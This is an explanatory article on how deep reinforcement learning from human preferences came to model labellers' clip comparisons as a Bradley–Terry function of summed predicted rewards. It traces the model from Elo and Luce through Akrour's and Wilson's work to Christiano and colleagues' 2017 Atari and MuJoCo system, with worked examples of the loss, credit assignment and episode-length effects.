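# How summed reward became the standard model of human comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

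## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences is a way to train an artificial agent towards a goal that nobody can state exactly. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. From those choices a neural network learns to assign a number, called a reward, to each moment of behaviour, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Since people judge whole clips and the network scores single moments, the method needs an assumption about how the scores relate to the choices. Nearly every version assumes that the chance a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve works from 2017 to 2022 that rely on this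 assumption.

### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, plays a video game or runs a heater, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action. Usually the environment then gives it a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network.

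The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The observation is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is mostly random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the agent learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that earns more reward.

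An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in it. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Researchers often discount it, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning maximizes the return, so an agent will accept low rewards now if they lead to higher ones later. For example, the thermostat heats a cold room for several steps even though it gets no reward until the room is warm.

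A segment is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory, and it is called a clip when shown to a person as video. The sum of the rewards inside a segment is its partial return. Unlike the return, it leaves out any rewards that come after the segment. Suppose the thermostat's heater is on in one segment and the room warms from 55 to 60 degrees, while in another the heater is off and the room cools from 60 to 55. Both segments have a partial return of zero, since neither gets near the target. But the return from the start of the first is probably much higher, because the room is warming toward the target.

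### Why learn the reward from people

The thermostat's designer can write the reward in one line, but for many tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is not clear which function would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A designer can try a rough approximation, but an agent that maximizes it often gets a high score while behaving wrongly. Lambert likewise traces the whole field to problems that are hard to specify.

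If a person can demonstrate the task, inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from the demonstrations, or imitation learning can copy the behaviour directly. Neither helps much when the person cannot do the task, as with controlling a robot that has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A person could also reward the agent directly as it acts, but Christiano and colleagues rule this out because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much of the person's time.

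The solution was to train a network, called the reward model, to supply rewards in place of a person. People called labellers compare clips from a small sample of the agent's behaviour (less than 1% of it in the 2017 experiments, which used Atari games and simulated robots). The reward model is fitted to their judgements and supplies a reward for the rest. Labellers compare clips instead of scoring them because Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for training the reward model.

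### From chess ratings to clips

Comparisons record wins and losses, but the agent needs numerical rewards. Chess federations had the same problem, because they couldn't measure a player's strength from a list of moves but did have the results of games. The rating system that Arpad Elo devised for American chess turns those results into a number for each player. The expected score depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and a player rated 200 points above should score about 76%, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters.

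Elo's system, in the form now in common use, is a special case of a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item *i* a positive strength *p*ᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths must be positive, but a neural network's output can be any number, so researchers commonly write each strength as the exponential of a score, *p*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ). The score can be negative, zero or positive.

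Psychologists and economists reached the same formula by studying how people choose. They call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule, after work by Roger Shepard in 1957 and Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce took as an axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. If this holds, each option has a strength, and people choose it with probability proportional to its strength. The formula was therefore already in use both for ranking competitors and for modeling human choice when reinforcement learning adopted it, and Christiano and colleagues cite it in both roles.

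What they put in the place of the chess rating was a sum. Write *r̂*(*o*, *a*) for the reward that the network predicts for action *a* after observation *o*. The score of segment σ¹ is then the total of these predictions over its steps,

$$R_1 = \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t),$$

and *R*₂ is the same total for segment σ². The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first segment is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R_1}{\exp R_1 + \exp R_2} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R_1 - R_2))}.$$

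The middle expression is the softmax form. Dividing the top and bottom of its fraction by exp *R*₁ gives the logistic form on the right. Both express the summed-reward model, also known as the partial-return preference model.

The reward model computes a clip's score afresh from the steps in it, whereas a chess player has a stored rating that changes after each game. A stored rating for a clip would be worthless, because the clip may appear in only one comparison. Steps resemble one another across clips, so a few hundred comparisons can inform the score of a clip that no labeller has seen.

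The underlying formula has hardly changed since. *RENEW* (2026) gives both its softmax and logistic forms, although the network it trains predicts how an environment behaves and does not specify a task.

### The loss, and one example worked through

Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the labels. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. Each comparison carries a label made of two numbers, μ₁ and μ₂, which add up to 1. If the labeller prefers the first clip the label is (1, 0), and if the second, (0, 1). A labeller who finds the clips equally good produces the label (0.5, 0.5), so that a tie counts as half a vote for each. In the 2017 system labellers could also answer that they were unable to compare the clips, and those pairs dropped out of the data. The loss is

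$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons collected so far and the logarithm is the natural one. To minimize this loss is to find the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices would have been most probable.

Suppose two clips each last three steps. Clip 1 has predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and clip 2 has predicted rewards of 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The sums are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73. On the chess rating scale, this difference of 1 is about 174 points. If the labeller chooses clip 1, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chooses clip 2, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. If the labeller declares a tie, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.81.

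Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to any one predicted reward in clip 1 is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 when the labeller chose clip 1. The slope is the same for all three steps, even though their predicted rewards differ, and it is +0.27 for each step of clip 2. A single comparison therefore pushes the predicted rewards up equally for every step of the chosen clip and down equally for every step of the other. It doesn't show which step led the labeller to choose that clip. The network can learn this only from many comparisons, as some kinds of step keep appearing in the chosen clips.

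Comparisons also don't determine the level of the rewards. Adding 5 to every predicted reward in the example raises the sums to 16 and 15, but the difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 0.73. Any constant cancels as long as the two clips are equally long, as they normally are. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing the predicted rewards to an average of zero before the agent used them. The choice of level is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but Knox and colleagues point out that it matters a lot when the agent's behaviour affects how soon an episode ends. If an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to get out quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is to stay in the maze for ever. Under the summed-reward model, both sets of rewards fit comparisons between equal-length clips equally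 well.

Scaling the rewards, however, does change the predictions. Doubling all the rewards in the example increases the difference to 2 and the predicted preference for clip 1 to 0.88. Multiplying them by ten instead makes the prediction nearly certain. The size of the learned rewards therefore partly reflects how consistent the labellers were. If they often contradict the model, the best fit has small differences in reward between clips.

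### Two assumptions in one formula

The summed-reward model combines two assumptions about how people compare clips, and either could hold without the other. The first is that labellers sometimes choose the clip with the lower score, with a probability given by a logistic curve. That probability is close to one half when the scores are nearly equal and falls as the gap widens. The second is that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it.

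A researcher can change the logistic curve and keep the sum, as Christiano and colleagues did. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that a labeller responds at random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95. They also dropped the curve, and all noise with it, when they defined a reward function as generating someone's preferences if the person always prefers the segment whose rewards add up to more.

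The second assumption, that a segment's score is its summed reward, can change without changing the first, the logistic curve. Knox and colleagues show that the step from softmax to logistic form works for any segment score. They keep the logistic curve and replace the sum with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. A smaller change would be to discount rewards within the segment. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the plain sum can be interpreted as assuming the labeller is indifferent to when things happen in the segment, and that discounting would also have been reasonable.

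The assumption that a clip's score is its summed reward probably matters more than the assumption of a logistic curve. Any other curve that rises with the difference in scores would change only how likely a labeller is predicted to be to prefer one clip, not which clip is predicted to be preferred. A different score can reverse that prediction, or predict a preference between clips whose sums are equal. For example, with the thermostat's own reward, the summed-reward model predicts an even split between the clip of the warming room and the clip of the cooling one, though most people would presumably pick the first.

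## From comparing whole trajectories to comparing short clips

The two thermostat clips tie only because they are cut short. Much of the work that Christiano and colleagues built on avoided this problem by using judgements of whole trajectories. One group had already moved to short runs in 2012, but both runs in a pair began in the same state. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also dropped the requirement of a shared starting state.

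### Whole trajectories

In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag took up a problem from swarm robotics in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. An engineer may know what a swarm should achieve without knowing what reward would make each robot do its part. She can't demonstrate the behaviour either, since she can't take the place of one robot. But she can watch a run and say whether it was better than an earlier one. In their method, the robot ran a policy for a fixed number of steps (2,000 in a maze task), and an expert ranked the run against the previous ones. The robot learned a score from the rankings, searched for a policy with a higher score, and demonstrated that policy next.

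To compute the score, the robot sorted its sensor and motor readings into groups of similar readings and recorded the fraction of time that a run spent in each group. The score was a weighted sum of these fractions. If each of the *H* steps falls into one group, and *n*ᵢ steps fall into group *i*, then

$$J = \sum_i w_i \frac{n_i}{H} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_t w_{c(t)},$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of group *i* and *c*(*t*) is the group of step *t*. The right-hand side is the average weight per step. For runs of equal length, ranking by this average is the same as ranking by a sum of per-step rewards. So the idea that a judgement reflects a sum over steps is older than the use of neural networks for it, and at first it applied to whole runs. The Bradley–Terry curve was absent. Akrour and colleagues instead looked for small weights that put each preferred run at least one point ahead of the other,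 with a penalty for any shortfall.

A program stood in for the human expert in these experiments. In the maze, it preferred the run that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was under 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. On average the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations, against 140 for a search that used the same judgements but learned no score. Every run in the maze began in the same place, but in another task, where two robots had to explore an arena together, the robots began at random positions. Akrour and colleagues regarded the effect of the starting position as noise, and suggested reducing it by ignoring the first stretch of each run.

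A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) kept the same kind of score in *APRIL* but tried to ask the expert fewer questions. The expert compared each new run only with the best one so far, and the algorithm chose runs whose ranking would be most useful. One task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, always starting from the same position at zero speed. The other was to set the drug dose for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months, always starting with the same tumour size and no toxicity. About 15 comparisons were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration.

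Programs again made the comparisons. Because whole trajectories include the outcome, the programs could judge by that instead of adding something up over the run. The cancer program ranked patients by the total of tumour size and toxicity at the end of treatment, with lower totals being better. The car program ranked runs by how soon the car reached the top or, if it never did, how close it came. The learned score was still an average over steps, but it could reproduce these rankings well enough to find good policies.

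*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) then added a model of the user's mistakes. The score was again linear in features of the whole demonstration, such as the time spent in each cell of a grid. The model assumed that users make mistakes only when two scores are within a certain margin of each other, and are more likely to do so as the scores get closer. Demonstrations lasted 300 steps in the grid, 3,000 in a pole-balancing task and up to 30,000 on a simulated bicycle. All three experiments used simulated users. A real humanoid robot, Nao, also learned simple movements such as raising a hand. Its demonstrations were only 10 steps long and always began in the same state. It needed 10 comparisons in the simpler version of the task and 24 in the harder one. Akrour and colleagues do not state who judged the robot.

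They themselves wrote in 2014 that having to watch a long demonstration makes ranking mistakes more likely. In all three papers, they also suggested that an expert may like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it, and that a later method might identify that fragment. In the 2014 paper's version of this idea, the computer would ask the user directly whether the problem was its dancing or its running.

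### Short runs from a shared start

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for judgements of much shorter runs. Their agent chose a state, ran two policies from it for a small number of steps, and asked which run was closer to the desired behaviour. Ten steps were enough for the hill-climbing car. For a bicycle they used 300 steps, which is a few seconds of riding because the simulator's time steps are short. A complete episode lasts 30,000 steps, so it would take a hundred times as long to watch.

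The score was different too. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like what this policy would have done from the same state. The distance between two runs is the difference between their states plus the difference between their actions, added up over the steps. If *d*(σ) is the expected distance between run σ and a run of the target policy, the probability that the expert prefers the first run is

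$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\sigma^2) - d(\sigma^1)}{s}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and *s* controls how often the expert errs.

This score is also a sum over steps, but its terms are not rewards in the usual sense, because the same action in the same state can be close to the target in one run and far from it in another, depending on where the run began. The score measures how well the agent did given its starting point, which makes it more like regret than partial return. Christiano and colleagues say that their way of collecting feedback closely follows this work. They kept the comparison between pairs of short runs but replaced the score with a summed reward.

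Wilson and colleagues argued that pairs of short demonstrations are intuitive and manageable for an expert to assess. This sounds right, but they didn't test it with people. Their expert was a program that had a hand-designed target policy and answered according to the formula above, so it sometimes made mistakes. The agent learned the target behaviour in all four tasks, so the method works when the expert answers as the formula assumes, but they didn't test whether people answer that way.

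The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and someone to decide which states are worth starting from. For the bicycle task, Wilson and colleagues used only states close to balance. From most other positions the bicycle goes out of control whatever the rider does, so two policies would look much the same. Short demonstrations took up less of the expert's time than long ones, but Akrour and colleagues objected in *Programming by Feedback* that choosing the starting states takes considerable knowledge of the task.

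### The wider field in 2017

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes three kinds of preference that an expert can express: between two actions in a given state, between two states, and between two trajectories. Preferences between trajectories were the most common and arguably the easiest for the expert to give, because the expert can judge each trajectory by its outcome.

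An expert comparing actions or states may be judging the immediate benefit or the eventual result. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues treat these as different kinds of judgment that need different models. Several methods they cover assume that someone who prefers one state to another is comparing the returns expected from them. They don't raise this issue for trajectories, presumably because a complete trajectory already shows its result. But the issue returns with a clip of a second or two, which falls between a single state and a complete trajectory. A labeller could be judging what happens in the clip or where it seems to be heading.

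According to the survey, splitting a judgement of a trajectory into scores for single steps requires the expert's evaluation to have the Markov property, meaning that the worth of a step depends on the current state and action and not on the history. This condition can easily fail if the expert knows more about the situation than the state description contains, and the split is then prone to error. Christiano and colleagues' method depends on this condition, as do the other methods in the survey that learn per-step rewards.

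### What the cut leaves out

A clip's sum leaves out the rewards before and after the clip, so the better clip can come from the worse episode. Suppose two walking robots start from the same spot, and the reward for each step is the distance covered in metres. Robot A shuffles for three steps, lunges forward for three, then falls over and lies still. Robot B walks at a steady half metre per step. The labeller sees only steps 4 to 6, when Robot A is lunging forward.

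| | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–6 (the clip) | Steps 7–10 | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Robot B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Robot A's summed reward is 2 lower than the other robot's over the whole episode but 0.9 higher over the clip. The summed-reward model would therefore give robot A a 12% chance of being preferred if the labeller compared whole episodes, but gives it a 71% chance when the labeller compares the clips.

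This reversal does no harm if the labeller judges by the distance covered in the clip. The reward model then learns, correctly, that distance is good. The labeller doesn't need to know which episode was better, because the agent maximizes the learned reward over the whole episode and learns by trial and error that lunging leads to a fall, after which it can't cover any more distance.

The labeller may see robot A pitching forward, expect it to fall and pick robot B. The summed-reward model can only fit this choice by giving the steps of the lunge a lower total reward than the steps of the steady walk, although the lunge covered more ground. The reward then includes the labeller's forecast. An agent that adds up these rewards counts the fall twice, first in the low reward for lunging and again in the distance it loses by lying on the floor. This may sometimes help, since it warns the agent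 early, but the model assumes that the labeller compares only the rewards within the clips.

When labellers compare whole episodes that start from the same state, it hardly matters whether they judge by summed reward, by likely outcome, or by how far each episode falls short of the best achievable return. Nothing happens after the last step, so they have no later outcome to predict. The best achievable return is the same for both episodes, so the one with the higher return also falls less short of it. Methods that used whole trajectories could therefore add up rewards without deciding how people judge. With short clips, judging by the sum and judging by the likely outcome can give opposite answers, and the summed-reward formula assumes that people judge by the sum.

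### Clips that begin in different states

Christiano and colleagues also dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state. They could not assume that the system can be reset to an arbitrary state. They also could not draw starting states at random, because in tasks as complex as theirs the agent would never reach most of those states. They took their clips from the agent's ordinary experience instead, and they note in the conference version of the paper that two clips almost never start from the same state.

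Suppose one clip shows a robot that is already running but slows down, covering 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 metres in three steps. Another shows a robot that gets up off the ground in two steps and covers 0.3 metres in the third. If the reward is the distance covered in metres, the sums are 1.5 and 0.3, and the running robot has a 77% chance of being preferred under the summed-reward model. But the running robot happened to start its clip with an advantage, and it was slowing down. A labeller who allows for the starting positions may well choose the robot that got up.

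Wirth and colleagues describe this ambiguity in general terms in their survey. Trajectories with different starting states are solutions to different problems, so a preference between them could be due to the starting state or the policy. Wirth and colleagues add that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with such preferences in practice. This is surprising, because Christiano and colleagues had reported doing so, and the survey discusses Christiano's method at several points.

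Christiano and colleagues accept that different starting states complicate "the interpretation of human comparisons", but they say that their algorithm overcomes the difficulty even when labellers don't understand how the algorithm works. Their evidence is that the agents learned most of the tasks. This is good evidence that the labels contained enough information about the reward, but much weaker evidence about how people dealt with unequal starts, because an agent can learn from labels that fit the model only roughly. The written instructions also told labellers how to treat the agent's situation at the start of a clip, which may have removed some of the ambiguity.

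### Why clips of one or two seconds

The main reason for the cut was to save the labeller's time. In the arXiv version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues report that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group did in its 2012 and 2014 experiments, using less than ten times as much human time. This implies that each comparison took less than a tenth as long. In the NeurIPS version, they write instead that comparing whole trajectories would take about ten times as much human time per data point.

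The two statements roughly agree, but neither can come from timing people on both kinds of comparison. Programs made the judgements in the 2012 experiments and in all the simulated tasks of 2014, so the time people would need to compare whole trajectories must be an estimate. The time for clips is better established. Labellers took 3 to 5 seconds on the average pair, so the 700 comparisons used for each simulated-robot task would take between 35 and 58 minutes.

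Christiano and colleagues found, without giving figures, that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, so doubling a clip's length made the comparison more useful, but less than twice as useful. If time were the only consideration, the best clip would therefore be a single frame.

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, labellers needed a while to understand the situation, so a shorter clip was no quicker to judge. With longer clips, the time grew roughly linearly with the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in this linear range. The conference version gives a slightly different account, in which shortening clips below one or two seconds in early experiments did not significantly reduce the time per label, and so seemed less efficient per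 second of human time.

The rule makes sense given the finding about frames. Up to the chosen length, a longer clip gives more information and takes the labeller about the same time to compare. Beyond that length, if the labeller's time grows in proportion to the clip, doubling the clip doubles the time but less than doubles the information. The information per second of the labeller's time is therefore highest near the length where that time begins to rise. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games (25 time steps).

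The best clip length presumably depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were often easier to compare in Atari games because they give more context than single frames. They also suggested that short clips may have been too confusing in the game Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

### The test with one-step segments

Christiano and colleagues also tested how much the clips contributed by cutting each one to a single step. They trained agents this way on the simulated-robot tasks with 700 labels each, averaging over five runs. Performance differed greatly from that with longer clips, and they concluded that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They did not try this on Atari because the reward model there takes several consecutive frames as input.

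One reason clips did better is that a comparison of two clips of 15 to 60 steps involves 30 to 120 predicted rewards, while a comparison of two single steps involves only two. Single steps also produce more ties. Points are often rare in Atari games, so two moments picked at random will usually both have a reward of zero, and a labeller who goes by the reward can't prefer either. Christiano and colleagues report that comparing clips instead of individual states kept ties from ever making up a large majority of their data.

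The labels in the ablation came from a scripted teacher, a program that preferred whichever segment had the higher sum of the task's true reward. The experiment therefore shows that longer segments give the reward model more information when the labeller judges by summed reward. It could not show that people judge that way.

Longer clips were more helpful per clip when people did the labelling. Together with the response times, this is a good reason to use clips of one or two seconds when the labeller's time is scarce. But it doesn't show how labellers judged the clips. Longer clips would make their answers more useful if they added up the good and bad events, because there would be more events to add, but also if they used the extra context to guess what would happen next. The clip-length experiments measured how much the agent learned from each label and how long the labels took to collect.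 To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to show people pairs like the lunging robot and the steady one, where the sum and the likely outcome disagree, and record which they chose.

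## The 2017 Atari and MuJoCo system

Christiano and colleagues ran no such test. They wanted to show that people could train deep reinforcement learning agents with a practical amount of human feedback. This required a working system, and the summed-reward model was one part of it. They tried the system on seven Atari games and on eight simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

### The training loop

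Christiano and colleagues describe three processes that run asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts in its environment and learns from the predicted rewards. The second takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a labeller. The third refits the reward model to the labels and passes the new version to the agent.

At the start the reward model's outputs are arbitrary, and an agent trained on them could learn bad behaviour that it never unlearns. The system therefore collects a first batch of comparisons from an untrained policy. This batch makes up 25% of all the comparisons in the robot tasks and contains 500 comparisons in each Atari game. In Atari, the system also trains the reward model on this batch for 200 passes before the agent begins to learn. It then collects labels at a falling rate as the agent trains, so that later comparisons cover newly learned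 behaviour. In the robot tasks the rate is proportional to 2,000,000/(*T* + 2,000,000) after *T* time steps, so it halves over the first two million steps.

To choose the pairs, the system trains three reward models. It trains each on its own random resample of the labels, in which some labels appear several times and others not at all, so the models' predictions tend to differ where the labels are inconclusive. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the labeller those on which the three predictions vary most. A label will probably add more information when the predictions for a pair are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 than when all three are 0.8. To produce the agent's reward, the system normalizes each model's output separately and averages the results.

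The reward model for the robot tasks is a small network with two layers of 64 units. The Atari reward model is a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, and takes the last four frames of the game as input. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen because the network could otherwise have inferred the reward from it.

The agent learns from the predicted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The robots used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The Atari agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which compares the results of actions with an estimate of the return expected from the current state. Christiano and colleagues preferred algorithms of this kind because they work well when the reward function changes during training. The reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at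 every step, but labellers never give one. One score per clip would have been too coarse, because A2C updated the policy every five steps and an Atari clip lasts 25.

### How one label per clip becomes a reward per step

The sum supplies those rewards. To see how, take one comparison with label μ₁, and write Δ for *R*₁ − *R*₂ and *P* for the predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1. The loss for this comparison is

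$$L = -\mu_1 \log P - (1-\mu_1)\log(1-P), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The slope of the logistic curve is *P*(1 − *P*), so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\mu_1(1-P) + (1-\mu_1)P = P - \mu_1.$$

Every predicted reward in clip 1 enters Δ with a coefficient of +1, and every predicted reward in clip 2 with a coefficient of −1. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = P - \mu_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r^2_t} = -(P - \mu_1).$$

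Neither equation has the step number *t* on its right-hand side, so every step of a clip gets the same push, regardless of what happened in that step.

This looks too crude to teach the network anything about single steps. It works because the network has no separate reward for each step of each clip. Its weights are shared, so steps that look alike get similar rewards. Suppose for simplicity that the network can distinguish only a few kinds of step, with one reward for each kind. If kind *k* occurs *n*¹ₖ times in clip 1 and *n*²ₖ times in clip 2, the slope for its reward is

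$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_k} = (P-\mu_1)\,(n^1_k - n^2_k).$$

For each kind of step, only the difference between its counts in the two clips matters. Take two 25-step clips of Pong. In clip 1, the ball passes the opponent's paddle on one step and the other 24 are uneventful. In clip 2, all 25 are uneventful. The model starts at *P* = 0.5, and the labeller chooses clip 1. This single label for the whole clip raises the reward for the scoring step in proportion to 0.5 × 1. It also lowers the reward for uneventful steps in proportion to 0.5 × 1, because the 24 in clip 1 push that reward up and the 25 in clip 2 push it down.

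The counts can't separate events that always happen together. If the ball's approach to the far edge and the point that follows always fall in the same clip, the model can assign the reward to the approach, assign it to the point, or split it between them, and fit the labels equally well. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) describe this as a mismatch between training and use, because the labels constrain only the total for a segment but the agent relies on the values of single steps. Their method sums a learned advantage instead of a reward, and avoids the mismatch by updating the policy on whole segments.

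Other researchers have kept the rewards per step but tried to divide the credit less evenly. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, used a model of the environment to estimate which states matter most in a trajectory, and steered the predicted rewards towards those states. Their agents earned on average 20% more reward on one set of simulated tasks and 15% more on another, which suggests that equal credit wastes some of the information in the labels. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one and uses expert behaviour to set the weights. If step *t* has weight *w*ₜ, its push becomes *w*ₜ(*P* − μ₁), so the predicted rewards of steps with larger weights change more.

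### Labellers' mistakes and discounting

With the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the probability in the loss is not *P* itself but

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

The correction weakens labels that flatly contradict the model. When the labeller prefers clip 1, the slope for each of its steps becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = -\frac{0.9\,P(1-P)}{0.9P+0.05}.$$

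If the model gives clip 1 a 1% chance and the labeller chooses it anyway, the correction changes the slope from −0.99, which is close to the largest possible, to −0.15. In effect, the system treats the label as a probable mistake. The correction has little effect when the label is unsurprising. At *P* = 0.73, it changes the slope from −0.27 to −0.25. Each step of a clip still gets equal credit, because *P*′ depends on the rewards only through the two sums.

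The correction may not have been needed. Knox and colleagues added a term of this kind when they fitted the summed-reward model to 1,812 human comparisons from a grid-world task, and were surprised that it made no difference to how well the model predicted held-out answers. The open-source library imitation, which includes the 2017 method, sets the probability of a random answer to zero by default.

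Discounting within a clip would give later steps less credit, because the push on step *t* becomes γ^*t*(*P* − μ₁) for a discount factor γ. The footnote that describes discounting as reasonable also includes the option of inferring the labeller's own discounting from the data. At the rates the agents used, fixed discounting would have changed little within a clip. The Atari agents had γ = 0.99, which gives the last of 25 steps 79% of the weight of the first. No discount factor below 1 can represent a labeller who cares most about how a clip ends, because that requires weights that rise over time. Knox and colleagues add that psychologists and economists have firmly established that people don't usually discount exponentially, which is some reason to doubt any fixed factor below 1. The imitation library also offers a discount factor, but its default is 1, which gives the plain sum used in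 2017.

### Why every episode had the same length

The sum also leaves the level of the rewards open, as the earlier example with an added 5 showed. In general, if the two clips have lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, adding a constant *c* to every predicted reward changes the difference between the sums to

$$(R_1 + c\,\ell_1) - (R_2 + c\,\ell_2) = R_1 - R_2 + c\,(\ell_1 - \ell_2).$$

When the clips are equally long, the last term vanishes. But the agent adds up rewards over whole episodes, so an episode of *T* steps gains *cT* in undiscounted return. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change the best policy. If the agent's behaviour affects *T*, a positive constant favours long episodes, as in the maze example, and a negative one favours short episodes.

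Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to an average of zero. This selects one constant, but it may not be the right one. A novice agent whose steps all score below average would still gain by ending the episode early.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all episodes of variable length. The robot tasks normally end when certain measurements leave a set range, for example when the robot falls. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward and let the episode continue. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, which made play one continuous episode for the agent. The scripted teacher applied a penalty whenever a game ended, except in Pong.

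They gave a different reason. They wanted the agent to learn the goal from human feedback alone, and the agent can learn something about the task from how an episode ends, even if it never sees the reward. The documentation for the imitation library gives the example of CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends when the pole falls. An agent that has learned only that rewards are positive, which is a single bit of information, will try to make the episode last, and it can do that only by balancing the pole. The library therefore stops with an error by default if episodes differ in length.

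*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks based on this effect. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step earns a reward of +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two versions of an imitation-learning algorithm matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second, because they were biased towards long episodes. Comparing equally long clips from before the episode ends would not help here, because the two clips in every pair have the same summed reward in both tasks.

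Knox and colleagues later suggested that the cancelling constant may partly explain why researchers so often force episodes to a fixed length, since the summed-reward model does badly when lengths vary. They found no earlier work that justified the practice this way, and the 2017 paper doesn't either, so this is a guess about why the practice lasted, not an account of how it began. But the two reasons are closely related. When episodes can end early, much depends on the sign of the reward, which the comparisons don't supply. The agent may then succeed or fail because of an arbitrary choice of constant, and either way the result is weak evidence about the labels.

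The failure was severe in their own grid-world task, where each move gives a negative reward and the episode ends at a destination or a crash. They scored the learned behaviour on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible. When they left out clips in which the episode ended before the clip did, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret-based model scored 0.999. Including those clips helps the summed-reward model because steps after the ending count as zero, so the two clips in a pair can have different numbers of steps before the ending and the constant no longer cancels. This assumes that people see the time after the ending as worth nothing, which Knox and colleagues say may not always be true.

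### Results on the simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in each task. One learned from human labels, one from a scripted teacher's labels, and one directly from the true reward.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs behind each human-label curve | 1 | 1 |
| Runs averaged in every other curve | 5 | 3 |

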